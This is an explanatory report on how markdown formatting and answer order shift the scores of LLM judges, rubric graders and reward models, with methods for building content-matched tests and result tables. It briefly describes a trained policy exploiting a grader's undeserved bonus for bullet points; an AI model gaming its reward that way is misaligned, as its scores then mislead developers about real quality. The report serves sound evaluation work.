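# How formatting and answer order change the scores of LLM judges and reward models

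## How graders work and where presentation enters the score

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers need to know which of two models answers better, and during training they need a signal that marks some answers as better than others. People can make these judgments, but they are slow and expensive, so other models now do much of the grading. In this report, a grader is any model that scores or compares responses.

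A response's grade depends partly on its presentation, although it should depend on how well the content answers the question. The grade can change if the response uses bold type or bullet points, or if it appears after a competing response instead of before it. These effects distort rankings of models, and they can also distort the behavior of a model trained on the grades.

### Three kinds of grader

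A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. They then train the whole model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a human or machine annotator has chosen one response and rejected the other.

The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a form where the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

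P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model's probability that the chosen response is better is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31, and training would push the chosen score up relative to the rejected one more than twice as hard. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because only the difference matters. A bonus for bullet points therefore changes the result when only one of the responses has them. If two answers are equally good and one gains half a point from its bullets, the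 model gives a 62% probability that the bulleted answer is better.

A reward model's loss has no term for quality. If the chosen responses in the training data have more bullet points than the rejected ones, scoring bullet points higher lowers the loss, even if the annotators chose those responses for other reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes how a reward model may learn a coarse preference about format, and very little about subtle truthfulness, from a data set whose rejected responses are all obviously bad.

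An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers, often with no special training for the task. In pairwise grading, it receives a question and two answers and returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an early and influential prompt for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The prompt opens with instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, followed by the user's question and the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", all pasted in as text. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie.

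A rubric grader is an LLM judge that scores one response against written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, written separately for each prompt. In one version, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. "Essential" criteria had a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. A response that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses one optional criterion scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. In another version, the judge reads the response with the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

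The terms overlap in the literature. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), like much recent work, uses "rubric-based reward model" for a system that writes criteria and then judges responses against them. Under the definitions above, such a system is a rubric grader, even when its scores serve as rewards. In their survey of LLM judges, *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call a judge pointwise if it sees one response at a time and pairwise if it sees two.

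The choice between pointwise and pairwise grading depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Comparing ten systems with one another takes 45 comparisons per question, while a pointwise grader needs ten scores. But pointwise scores are often too coarse to separate two responses of similar quality, as *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) notes of subjective tasks. When the real difference is small, even a slight effect of presentation can decide the result.

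### What the grader reads

Here is a short answer about Mount Everest, first as prose and then in markdown, the plain-text notation that most chatbots use for formatting.

```
Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high. It stands on the border between
Nepal and China. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first climbed it
in 1953.
```

```
### Mount Everest

- Mount Everest is **8,849 metres** high.
- It stands on the border between **Nepal and China**.
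- Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first climbed it in **1953**.
```

The two versions contain identical sentences, and the heading adds only a name that is already in the first sentence. They are a content-matched pair, meaning that they have the same content and differ only in presentation.

In a chat window, a person sees the second version as a rendered page with a large heading, three round bullets and some bold type. A text grader normally gets the raw characters, including three hash signs, three hyphens and twelve asterisks, all split into tokens (the words and fragments of words that language models process). Some grading prompts refer to these characters explicitly. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) used a judge to check whether translations kept the formatting of the original, and the judge's prompt defines a heading by its hash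 sign or underlining and says that plain text is not a heading.

So a grader that prefers the second version may have learned that answers with such symbols tend to be good, or that people tended to choose them, but it cannot be responding to how easy the page is to look at. Either association can hold on average and still be wrong for the pair above, where the content is identical.

### Two routes into the score

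Presentation affects the score through both the formatting of the response and the layout of the grading prompt. Headings, lists and bold type are part of the response's text, so any grader that reads the response sees them too. The tester sets the layout of the grading prompt, including which of two answers comes first, the order of the criteria, and whether the scale runs from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1.

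Zheng and colleagues give an example of answer order changing a judge's verdict. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B had each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred GPT-3.5's answer as the more detailed when that answer came first. When the researchers swapped the two, it preferred Vicuna's, again citing greater detail. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 in the prompt not to let order influence its decision. GPT-4 mentioned order in neither explanation, so a reader who saw only one verdict would have had no reason to suspect its influence. Position bias is a net preference for the answer in one position, regardless of its content.

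Rubric graders don't compare rival answers, but they often choose from a list of options, and the order of that list can affect the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, shuffles the options for every evaluation. Each option, such as "mostly accurate", keeps the same numerical value wherever it appears, so a bias toward the first option no longer favors any particular score. A standard reward model reads one prompt and one response, with no list of options, so presentation affects its score mainly through the form of the response.

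Answer order and formatting need different remedies. A tester can reorder the answers in a grading prompt without changing their text. Formatting is harder to deal with, because someone must alter the response before grading or correct the score afterward. When the grades are used as rewards, training can change how many asterisks the policy (the model trained on those grades) writes, but not whether its answer goes into slot A or slot B.

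### The invariance that a test checks

A test of presentation starts from a claim about what should stay the same. If y and y′ are a content-matched pair of responses to a prompt x, their scores should be equal:

s(x, y) = s(x, y′)

For the order of two answers, let p(a, b) be the probability that the judge prefers a when a comes first and b second. Leaving ties aside, a judge that ignores order satisfies

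p(a, b) = 1 − p(b, a)

A judge with p(a, b) = 0.7 and p(b, a) = 0.6 is inconsistent across answer orders. It picks answer a 70% of the time when a comes first and 40% of the time when a comes second.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies it to systems that process documents, where changing only the file format flipped decisions. The tester doesn't need to know the correct score, only that the two inputs deserve the same one.

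How sure one can be that a change in presentation leaves quality the same depends on the change. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing toolkit from the research organization RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) alter only blank lines, runs of spaces and indentation, and expect the judge to keep its original score. An extra blank line probably wouldn't make an essay better. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) go further by removing bold type, a list, emojis or some other pattern from responses and leaving the rest alone. They argue that an unbiased grader should prefer the version with the pattern about 50% of the time.

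Formatting can help the reader. Eight steps for installing a program are easier to follow as a numbered list, and a grader that rewards the list may be correctly predicting what people will like. A departure from 50% is therefore not automatically an error. But the score then measures content and presentation together, which is a problem for anyone who reads it as a measure of accuracy or reasoning. If the tester wants to reward readability, it is better to make it a criterion with a known weight than to let the grader add an unknown amount.

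A request for a particular format is the clear exception to invariance. If the user asks for a table, a response without one fails part of the task, and its score should drop. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built on 25 types of instruction that a program can check, and developers have since turned such checks into rewards. In an example from *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), the user asks for tips for managing stress in at least three markdown bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The reward is 1 if the response meets both conditions and 0 otherwise, so removing the bullets from a correct response would rightly lower its reward to 0. *ExecRubrics* (2026) includes scoring code that searches the user's request for phrases such as "bullet list" or "as json" and marks down a response that lacks the requested format.

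Some requests imply a format without stating it. In Anthropic's *system prompts*, the standing instructions for its Claude models, the company tells Claude to avoid lists in casual or emotional conversations unless the user asks for one. By that standard, a bulleted reply to someone in distress who didn't ask for a list is worse. Rubrics can also include format. Lambert reprints a rubric for a question about museum exhibits, and one of its ten criteria is consistency of style and format. Under such a rubric, presentation may legitimately change the score, but only by the weight of that criterion. A clean test therefore uses prompts and rubrics that leave the format open, or keeps the requested format fixed and varies something else.

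### Bias and noise

LLM judges usually produce text by random sampling, so the same judge can give two different verdicts on the same input. A changed verdict therefore does not by itself show that presentation caused the change. Dev and colleagues test for this separately by submitting exact duplicates of an item and comparing the scores. A grader's noise floor is the rate at which its verdict changes when the same input is repeated, and any effect of formatting or order has to be distinguishable from it.

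Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise, which is random and goes in both directions, but not bias, which systematically favors the same kind of response. Suppose a judge's ratings on a ten-point scale vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge also gives bulleted answers an undeserved half point. Averaging 25 independent ratings of each answer cuts the standard deviation to 0.2 points but leaves the half point, which now looks more trustworthy. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, a common way to make its output less random, does not remove the bias either. A standard reward model computes its score without sampling, so it can be almost perfectly repeatable and still favor bullet points every time.

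Lambert's rule of thumb for training data is that human preferences are high in noise and low in bias, while the reverse is true of preferences from AI graders. The claim about AI graders fits what is known about LLM judges. The claim about humans needs qualifying for formatting, because Zhang and colleagues found that human annotators also favor bold type and lists, though generally less strongly than GPT-4 does.

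The distinction matters most when the grades become rewards. Reinforcement learning repeatedly makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Lambert describes it as a very strong optimizer that extracts whatever reward is available from the grader, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can usually change its format more easily than it can improve its answers. If a grader adds an undeserved half point for bullets, a developer who tests it before training can find the flaw before the policy learns to use bullets for the extra score.

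## Building a formatting test and reading its result

A formatting test gives a grader pairs of responses with the same content but different markup, and measures how strongly it favors one format over the other. The tester collects responses, makes a copy of each with different markup, checks that the content still matches, has the grader score each pair, and compares the results with what the grader does when nothing changes. Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to notice later because the grader will still score a flawed pair.

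### Choosing the seed responses

Zhang and colleagues took prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had seven open models answer them, and kept responses that already contained the pattern they wanted to test, such as bold type. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, started from 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. The mix of topics can determine the result. Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown on Soumik's factual questions but had no net preference on the creative ones. These figures are rough because each topic had only ten questions, but a test using only the creative questions would have found no net preference for markdown in this judge.

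The choice of seeds also determines which effect the test measures. Stripping markup from formatted responses measures the effect of formatting on responses that a model formatted, while adding markup to plain responses measures its effect on responses that a model left plain. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, a method for finding out which attributes a reward model responds to, warn that these two averages can differ substantially. For example, removing the step numbers from a recipe probably lowers its score more than numbering the points in a condolence note would raise the note's score.

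### Four ways to make a pair

The simplest method is a script that deletes markup characters by rule. Every word survives, and anyone can rerun the script and get the same pairs. But a script cannot always tell markup from content. If it treats asterisks as italics, it turns 2\*3\*4 into 234. If it treats every hash sign at the start of a line as a heading, it turns a comment in a Python program into a line of code. Tables are worse, because the position of a cell is part of its meaning:

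```
| City | January | July |
|------|---------|------|
| Oslo |         | 17   |
```

Without its bars and dashes, a table might read "City January July Oslo 17", and the reader can no longer tell which month had 17 degrees. Deleting markup by rule is safe for headings, bold type and simple lists. Responses with tables, code or formulas need special handling, or the tester should leave them out.

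A second method is to have a model write a response in markdown and then remove the formatting. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, made 500 pairs this way with GPT-4.1 mini, covering chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. They told the model to remove only the markdown syntax, without paraphrasing or adding anything. The model still has to write out the whole plain version, so it can change a word or drop a sentence. Bulleted text also often consists of fragments such as "Cost: low", which read badly when run together as a paragraph. A grader that scores the plain version lower may therefore be reacting to bad prose rather than to the missing markdown.

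The third method, having a model reformat existing text, gives more natural pairs, with real paragraphs on one side and a real list on the other, but it also leaves the most room for unwanted changes. Reber and colleagues added spelling mistakes to film reviews, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite one so that it no longer began with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A tester who compared the two versions would conclude that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel, even though the corrected spelling could explain the increase.

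Their remedy is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Applied to formatting, let D(y) be a rewrite of response y as plain text and F(y) a rewrite with formatting, and let r be the reward. The estimates are then

formatted seed: r(F(D(y))) − r(D(y))

plain seed: r(F(y)) − r(D(F(y)))

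Both texts in each comparison have passed through the rewriting model, so its habitual corrections tend to cancel. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased estimate if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction and affect the reward additively. Formatting rewrites may not fully meet the first condition. The model is likely to drop connecting words when it turns paragraphs into bullets and has to add them when it turns bullets into paragraphs, so the two texts can still differ in length after both rewrites.

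The fourth method changes only blank lines, spaces and indentation, as Dev and colleagues do in the layout tests of RAND's Judge Reliability Harness. This change is the least likely to affect quality, but it doesn't test the effect of headings, bold type or lists. Whitespace can still affect quality because indentation determines what a Python program does, and in markdown four spaces at the start of a paragraph can turn it into a code block. Dev and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write their variants, so some words may have changed. Comparing the two versions with all whitespace removed would catch such changes.

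### Checking the pairs before grading

Sun and colleagues used pattern matching to confirm that each markdown version contained valid markup and each plain version had none. They then read 50 random pairs and found no changes in meaning. This makes frequent changes unlikely, but at 95% confidence, nearly 6% of the pairs, or about 29 of the 500, could still differ in meaning.

A fault in the texts can produce a convincing false result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which three judges had to pick the true answer from each pair, in Turkish and English. One judge, GLM, was right 96% of the time in English but only about 64% in Turkish, and the gap persisted when Ballı raised the sample from 50 items to 500. When a different model wrote the Turkish answers, GLM was always right, which seemed to show an interaction between writer and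 judge.

Then Ballı read some of the Turkish items. A five-token limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also applied to the model that wrote the answers. Of its false answers, 81% were conversational openings such as "Of course" cut off after a few words, and 12% were copies of the true answer. When the writing model had a separate limit, GLM's accuracy on its answers rose from 61% in the earlier comparison to 100%. None of the statistical checks had found the fault, because they used only the verdicts.

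Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every condition before computing anything. To find at least one faulty item with confidence C when a share p of the items is faulty, the tester must read

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

items. For 99% confidence that means 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 459 if 1% are. Twenty items will therefore expose a broken script but not an occasional lost sentence. For pairs made by rule a computer can do the work. Ballı had a script change the first number in each of 50 sentences, made it silently skip 20 of them, and found all 20 by comparing each output with its source. A formatting test can do the same by deleting the markup from the formatted version and checking that the result equals the plain one.

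### The measures

Suppose a judge compares n pairs and prefers the formatted version in F of them and the plain version in P, with T ties. Zhang and colleagues report a win rate that counts a tie as half a win. Soumik reports a signed bias score b, which runs from −1 to 1:

win rate = (F + T/2) / n

b = P(prefers formatted) − P(prefers plain) = (F − P) / n

The win rate and b carry the same information, since b = 2 × win rate − 1. A win rate of 57.5%, for example, gives a b of 0.15. Neither shows how often the judge declared a tie. A judge that prefers the formatted version in 15% of pairs and declares a tie in the other 85% has the same b as a judge that never declares a tie and splits 57.5 to 42.5. The report should therefore include the share of ties.

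For a grader that gives each response a number, the natural measure is the format gap, the score of the formatted version minus the score of its plain twin:

Δ(x) = r(x, y_formatted) − r(x, y_plain)

A win rate computed from reward scores would count a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 2. The average gap reflects size, but it can be near zero when formatting raises the scores of half the responses and lowers the rest, so the spread matters too. Scores from different reward models also have no common unit, so Reber and colleagues standardize their effects to compare several models.

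In a pairwise test the formatted version also has to go into some slot. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes when the two trade places:

flip rate = (pairs with a different preferred answer after the swap) / n

It measures the effect of order. If the value is high, any preference for formatting may depend on where the formatted version appeared.

### How many pairs are enough

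Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every example containing the patterns under test. On 200 pairs it still preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time, which they call a significant bias. The usual calculation gives

standard error = √(0.575 × 0.425 / 200) ≈ 0.035

95% interval = 0.575 ± 1.96 × 0.035 ≈ 0.506 to 0.644

The result barely differs from chance. If two of the 200 verdicts had gone the other way, the interval would have included 50%. The study's table of existing graders also has 42 win rates, and about two of them would look significant even if formatting had no effect on any of these graders. By contrast, after the researchers added a small set of examples favoring bold type, the win rate reached 88%, with an interval of roughly 83.5% to 92.5%, which is too far above 50% to reasonably attribute to chance.

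A tester needs about 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57.5%, and about 780 for a true rate of 55%. Grading the same pairs repeatedly is no substitute for more pairs, because it adds no new texts. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample either, so a tester who does this with 50 pairs should calculate the confidence interval using a sample size of 50.

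### Measuring the noise floor

Setting a judge's temperature to zero does not guarantee the same verdict every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the version of four judges, set the temperature to zero, and ran each ten times on identical inputs. Their comparisons came from two standard benchmarks, with ten models' answers set against a fixed reference answer. The measure of disagreement for an item judged R times is

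disagreement = (run pairs with different verdicts) / (R(R − 1)/2)

If seven of ten runs favor the formatted answer and three favor the plain one, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs (47%) disagree. The noise floor is the average of this disagreement rate over all items. It ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other. Ayyagari suspects that the disagreement comes from how cloud services batch requests and distribute them over hardware, but did not test this.

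These averages understate the noise in a formatting test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a noise floor of 4.9% on one benchmark, but this came from only 12.5% of the items, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari interprets such items as mostly close calls, and a content-matched pair is a close call by design. A tester should therefore measure the noise floor on the test's own pairs rather than use a figure from a leaderboard.

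Random errors pull a win rate toward 50%, so they can hide a bias more easily than create one. In any measure that counts changed verdicts, however, noise looks like an effect. Suppose a judge picks the formatted version with probability 0.6 regardless of its position. Two independent verdicts on a pair then differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so swapping the order gives a 48% flip rate even though order has no influence. Repeating the same order would also give 48%, so only a higher flip rate after swapping would be evidence of an order effect.

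### The Judge Reliability Harness

In their March 2026 paper, Dev and colleagues tried RAND's harness on four benchmarks: PERSUADE, a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6; HarmBench, where the judge decides whether a response is harmful; FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety; and AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful multi-step requests. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with Claude Opus 4.5 replacing Sonnet on AgentHarm. The layout tests covered the first three benchmarks.

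A judge's score on a test is the percentage of items on which it gives the expected label. The table shows the average over the four judges. The three layout tests change only spacing and indentation.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Layout 2 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Layout 3 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
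| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Exact repeat | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Meaning reversed | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Essays written to a target score | 68.0% | not run | not run |

The table doesn't support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. On FORTRESS, as they acknowledge, the order is reversed, with every layout test scoring well above paraphrase. On PERSUADE, the layout tests score below paraphrase, but so does the exact repeat, in which nothing changed. The exact repeat scored 37.5% and the layout tests scored 35% to 52.5%, so we can't tell from these percentages how much of the shortfall is due to layout.

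Part of the difficulty is scoring against an expected label. If a judge gives an essay a 3 when the expected score is 4, it fails the item. If it still gives the essay a 3 after someone inserts blank lines, it fails again, even though the blank lines had no influence. A direct test of layout would compare the judge's scores for the original and altered essays.

The samples are also very small. Dev and colleagues used about ten items per test to limit cost and manual review, although the HarmBench percentages are more consistent with fifteen. For one judge with four correct answers out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples better than the formula used above, runs from about 17% to 69%. Averaging four judges reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem to, because all four grade the same items. The strongest evidence for a layout effect comes from HarmBench, where all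 three layout tests scored below the exact repeat. But one item there is worth about seven points of a judge's score, and the smallest of the three differences is 6.5 points.

The size of the errors on PERSUADE also weighs against the general claim. Averaged over the judges, the error was 0.95 points on the six-point scale after paraphrase, 0.50 and 0.68 in two of the layout tests, and 0.83 when nothing changed. Only the first layout test had a much larger error, at 1.30, and it is worth following up with a few hundred essays. Dev and colleagues are more careful in their ICLR abstract, where they call the experiments preliminary and say only that superficial changes, including formatting and paraphrasing, can cause failures.

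### The same bullet on short and long answers

The size of a formatting effect can depend on the text being formatted. Ballı tested this by adding only a hyphen and a space in front of an answer, then asking three judges which version was more faithful to the source text. The table gives the share of items on which each judge chose the bulleted version.

| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 words or more, Turkish |
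|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek tended to choose plain text for very short answers and the bulleted version for long ones. GLM's preference for the bulleted version weakened as answers got longer, and Gemini almost never chose it. The English and Turkish sets both consisted of very short answers, the Turkish ones because of the token limit. Ballı had at first taken their similar results to mean that language made no difference.

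The changes are far too large to be chance, but length may not be their only cause. The long Turkish answers came from a different model than the short ones. DeepSeek's figures for short answers also differ by 19 points between the two languages, so something besides length affected the results. Ballı also showed the two versions in one fixed order, so Gemini's near-zero figures could reflect either a strong bias against bullets or a tendency to pick the position that held the plain version when two answers say the same thing. The study does establish that a bullet's effect on a two-word answer is a poor predictor of its effect on a paragraph.

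### Controls for a sound test

Each pair should appear twice, once with the formatted version first and once with it second. If b is 0.8 in the first arrangement and 0.2 in the second, the average, 0.5, estimates the preference for formatting, and half the difference, 0.3, estimates the advantage of the first slot. This assumes that the two effects add. Soumik originally put markdown in the first slot every time and added copies with the order swapped in a revision. Ballı quotes the earlier range of style bias as 0.76 to 0.92, while the revised range is 0.10 to 0.76. Other revisions may explain part of the drop, but it is large for judges whose position bias on identical answers was at most 0.04. Testers should still swap the order when a judge shows little position bias on identical answers, because a tie is the obvious verdict on those.

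Mirroring also limits the damage from verdicts the software cannot read. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran an experiment where judges debated their verdicts, and recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. In a formatting test with markdown always in slot A, that rule would turn every unreadable verdict into a win for markdown. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable until the software forced a fixed output format. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of readable verdicts and the rule for handling the rest.

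The two versions should have nearly the same number of words, and the tester should report results separately for short and long responses, because length alone affects some judges. When Soumik compared answers with versions padded to about 2.8 times their length, Llama 3.3 70B favored the padded ones (b = 0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavored them (b = −0.12). A wordier markdown version would therefore gain with one judge and might lose with another, for reasons unrelated to markdown. Markup adds tokens even when the words are identical, and no pairing can remove that difference.

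Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times. Every judge should get the same number of runs, because the share of items on which a judge ever changes its verdict grows with the number of runs.

**A human check of the pairs.** People can check whether the two versions have the same content or say which they would rather read. Soumik asked for preferences. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose markdown in 57% of 60 verdicts on 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97%. The annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, little better than chance, and they saw rendered pages, not raw markup. The gap suggests that these four judges favor markdown more than people do, but two annotators are too few to establish the human rate. A third volunteer picked the first response all 30 times. Because the order was random, those verdicts split into 14 for markdown and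 16 for prose, and Soumik could discard them without distorting the result.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the content is equivalent. Three graduate students rated 250 pairs in which the body of the answer was identical and only superficial markers differed. They scored factual consistency, coherence, completeness and overall quality on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the two versions were equivalent. The researchers used an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the data rule out an average rating more than 0.30 points from 3 in either direction. An ordinary significance test could not have shown equivalence, since it may fail to find a difference only because the sample is small. All eight averages they tested passed.

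## How much markdown, lists and headings shift scores

Most graders prefer a formatted answer to the same answer in plain text, but the size of the preference varies widely by grader and by kind of markup. In the first broad measurement, Zhang and colleagues took 200 responses for each of several formatting patterns, made copies with only that pattern removed, and ran seven graders on the pairs.

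### Bold type, lists and emojis

The table gives each grader's win rate for the version with the pattern, so 50% means no net preference.

| Grader | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | general LLM with a judging prompt | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | LLM trained to judge | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | model trained to compare two answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
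| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | reward model with several sub-scores | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | FsfairX after retraining | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | chat model used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven models preferred bold type, most of them almost every time. The exception was Zephyr, a chat model rather than a purpose-built grader, which preferred the version without bold in 62.5% of pairs. Its reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the model before tuning.

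The graders' preferences varied more for lists than for bold type. ArmoRM chose the bold version in 98% of pairs but the list version in only 50.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower sensitivity to format to its separate sub-scores, but that doesn't explain the large effect of bold type. A developer who tested ArmoRM only on lists would have concluded that formatting didn't affect its choices.

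FsfairX chose the emoji version in just 15% of pairs, a bias as large as choosing it in 85%. Zhang and colleagues count only preferences in favor of a pattern as bias, so they describe FsfairX as biased on every pattern except emojis and exclamation marks. Training on FsfairX's scores would discourage emojis as well as encourage bold type.

OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained on data meant to remove several other biases, such as a preference for long answers. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, an increase too large to attribute to chance with 200 pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that the retraining did not explicitly address format. Reducing some biases can evidently leave another stronger, so developers have to retest each pattern afterward.

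GPT-4 Turbo preferred the list in 44.5% of pairs and the plain version in 2.5%, and rated the other 53% as ties. Excluding ties, it chose the list about 95% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, these shares imply a win rate of 71% for lists, not the 75.75% in the main table. The discrepancy is much larger for Zephyr, with 82% in the detailed results and 50% in the main table, so its preference on lists is unclear.

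Formatting could also reverse GPT-4's preference between two answers. In one example, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 ranked the one with more formal notation higher. When the other answer had bold type, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. In a second example, bold type and a numbered list reversed the ranking of two answers about the last word anyone will ever utter. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

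### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested complete markdown answers against plain prose, using five judges that were current in spring 2025. The table gives the bias score b, averaged over both answer orders. A positive b means that the judge favors markdown.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Coding | Factual | Instructions | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
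| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

The overall scores correspond to win rates from 55% for GPT-4o to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 50 questions, GPT-4o's +0.10 has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so it may have no preference. Its average may also hide a preference for markdown on factual questions and for prose in creative writing, though ten questions per topic are too few to be sure. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred bold type in 80% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs and plain text in 1%. The two tests differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a result for one model holds for its successor.

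Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every pair in Soumik's single-author study, so the results may partly reflect how that model lays out markdown and how well it writes the same content as prose. The study also can't separate the effect of headings from that of lists or bold type. Zhang and colleagues didn't include headings among their patterns, so neither study measures the effect of headings alone.

### When the worse answer has the better formatting

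In a matched pair, the two answers differ only in formatting, so even a very faint preference for markdown can decide every verdict. A score near 1 shows that the preference is consistent, but not how large a difference in quality it could outweigh. To measure that, a tester needs pairs in which the plainer answer is better.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind for reward models. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in the first three areas, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing the style of a stronger model. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used known solutions or program tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors, which people then checked.

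Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers serve as the detailed markdown versions. GPT-4o then removed the markdown to produce a detailed plain version, and summarized that to produce a concise one. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons:

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed plain | Incorrect, detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
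| **Correct, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed plain** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, detailed markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The hard score is the average accuracy in the three cells where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Here are the scores of five of the models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
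| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

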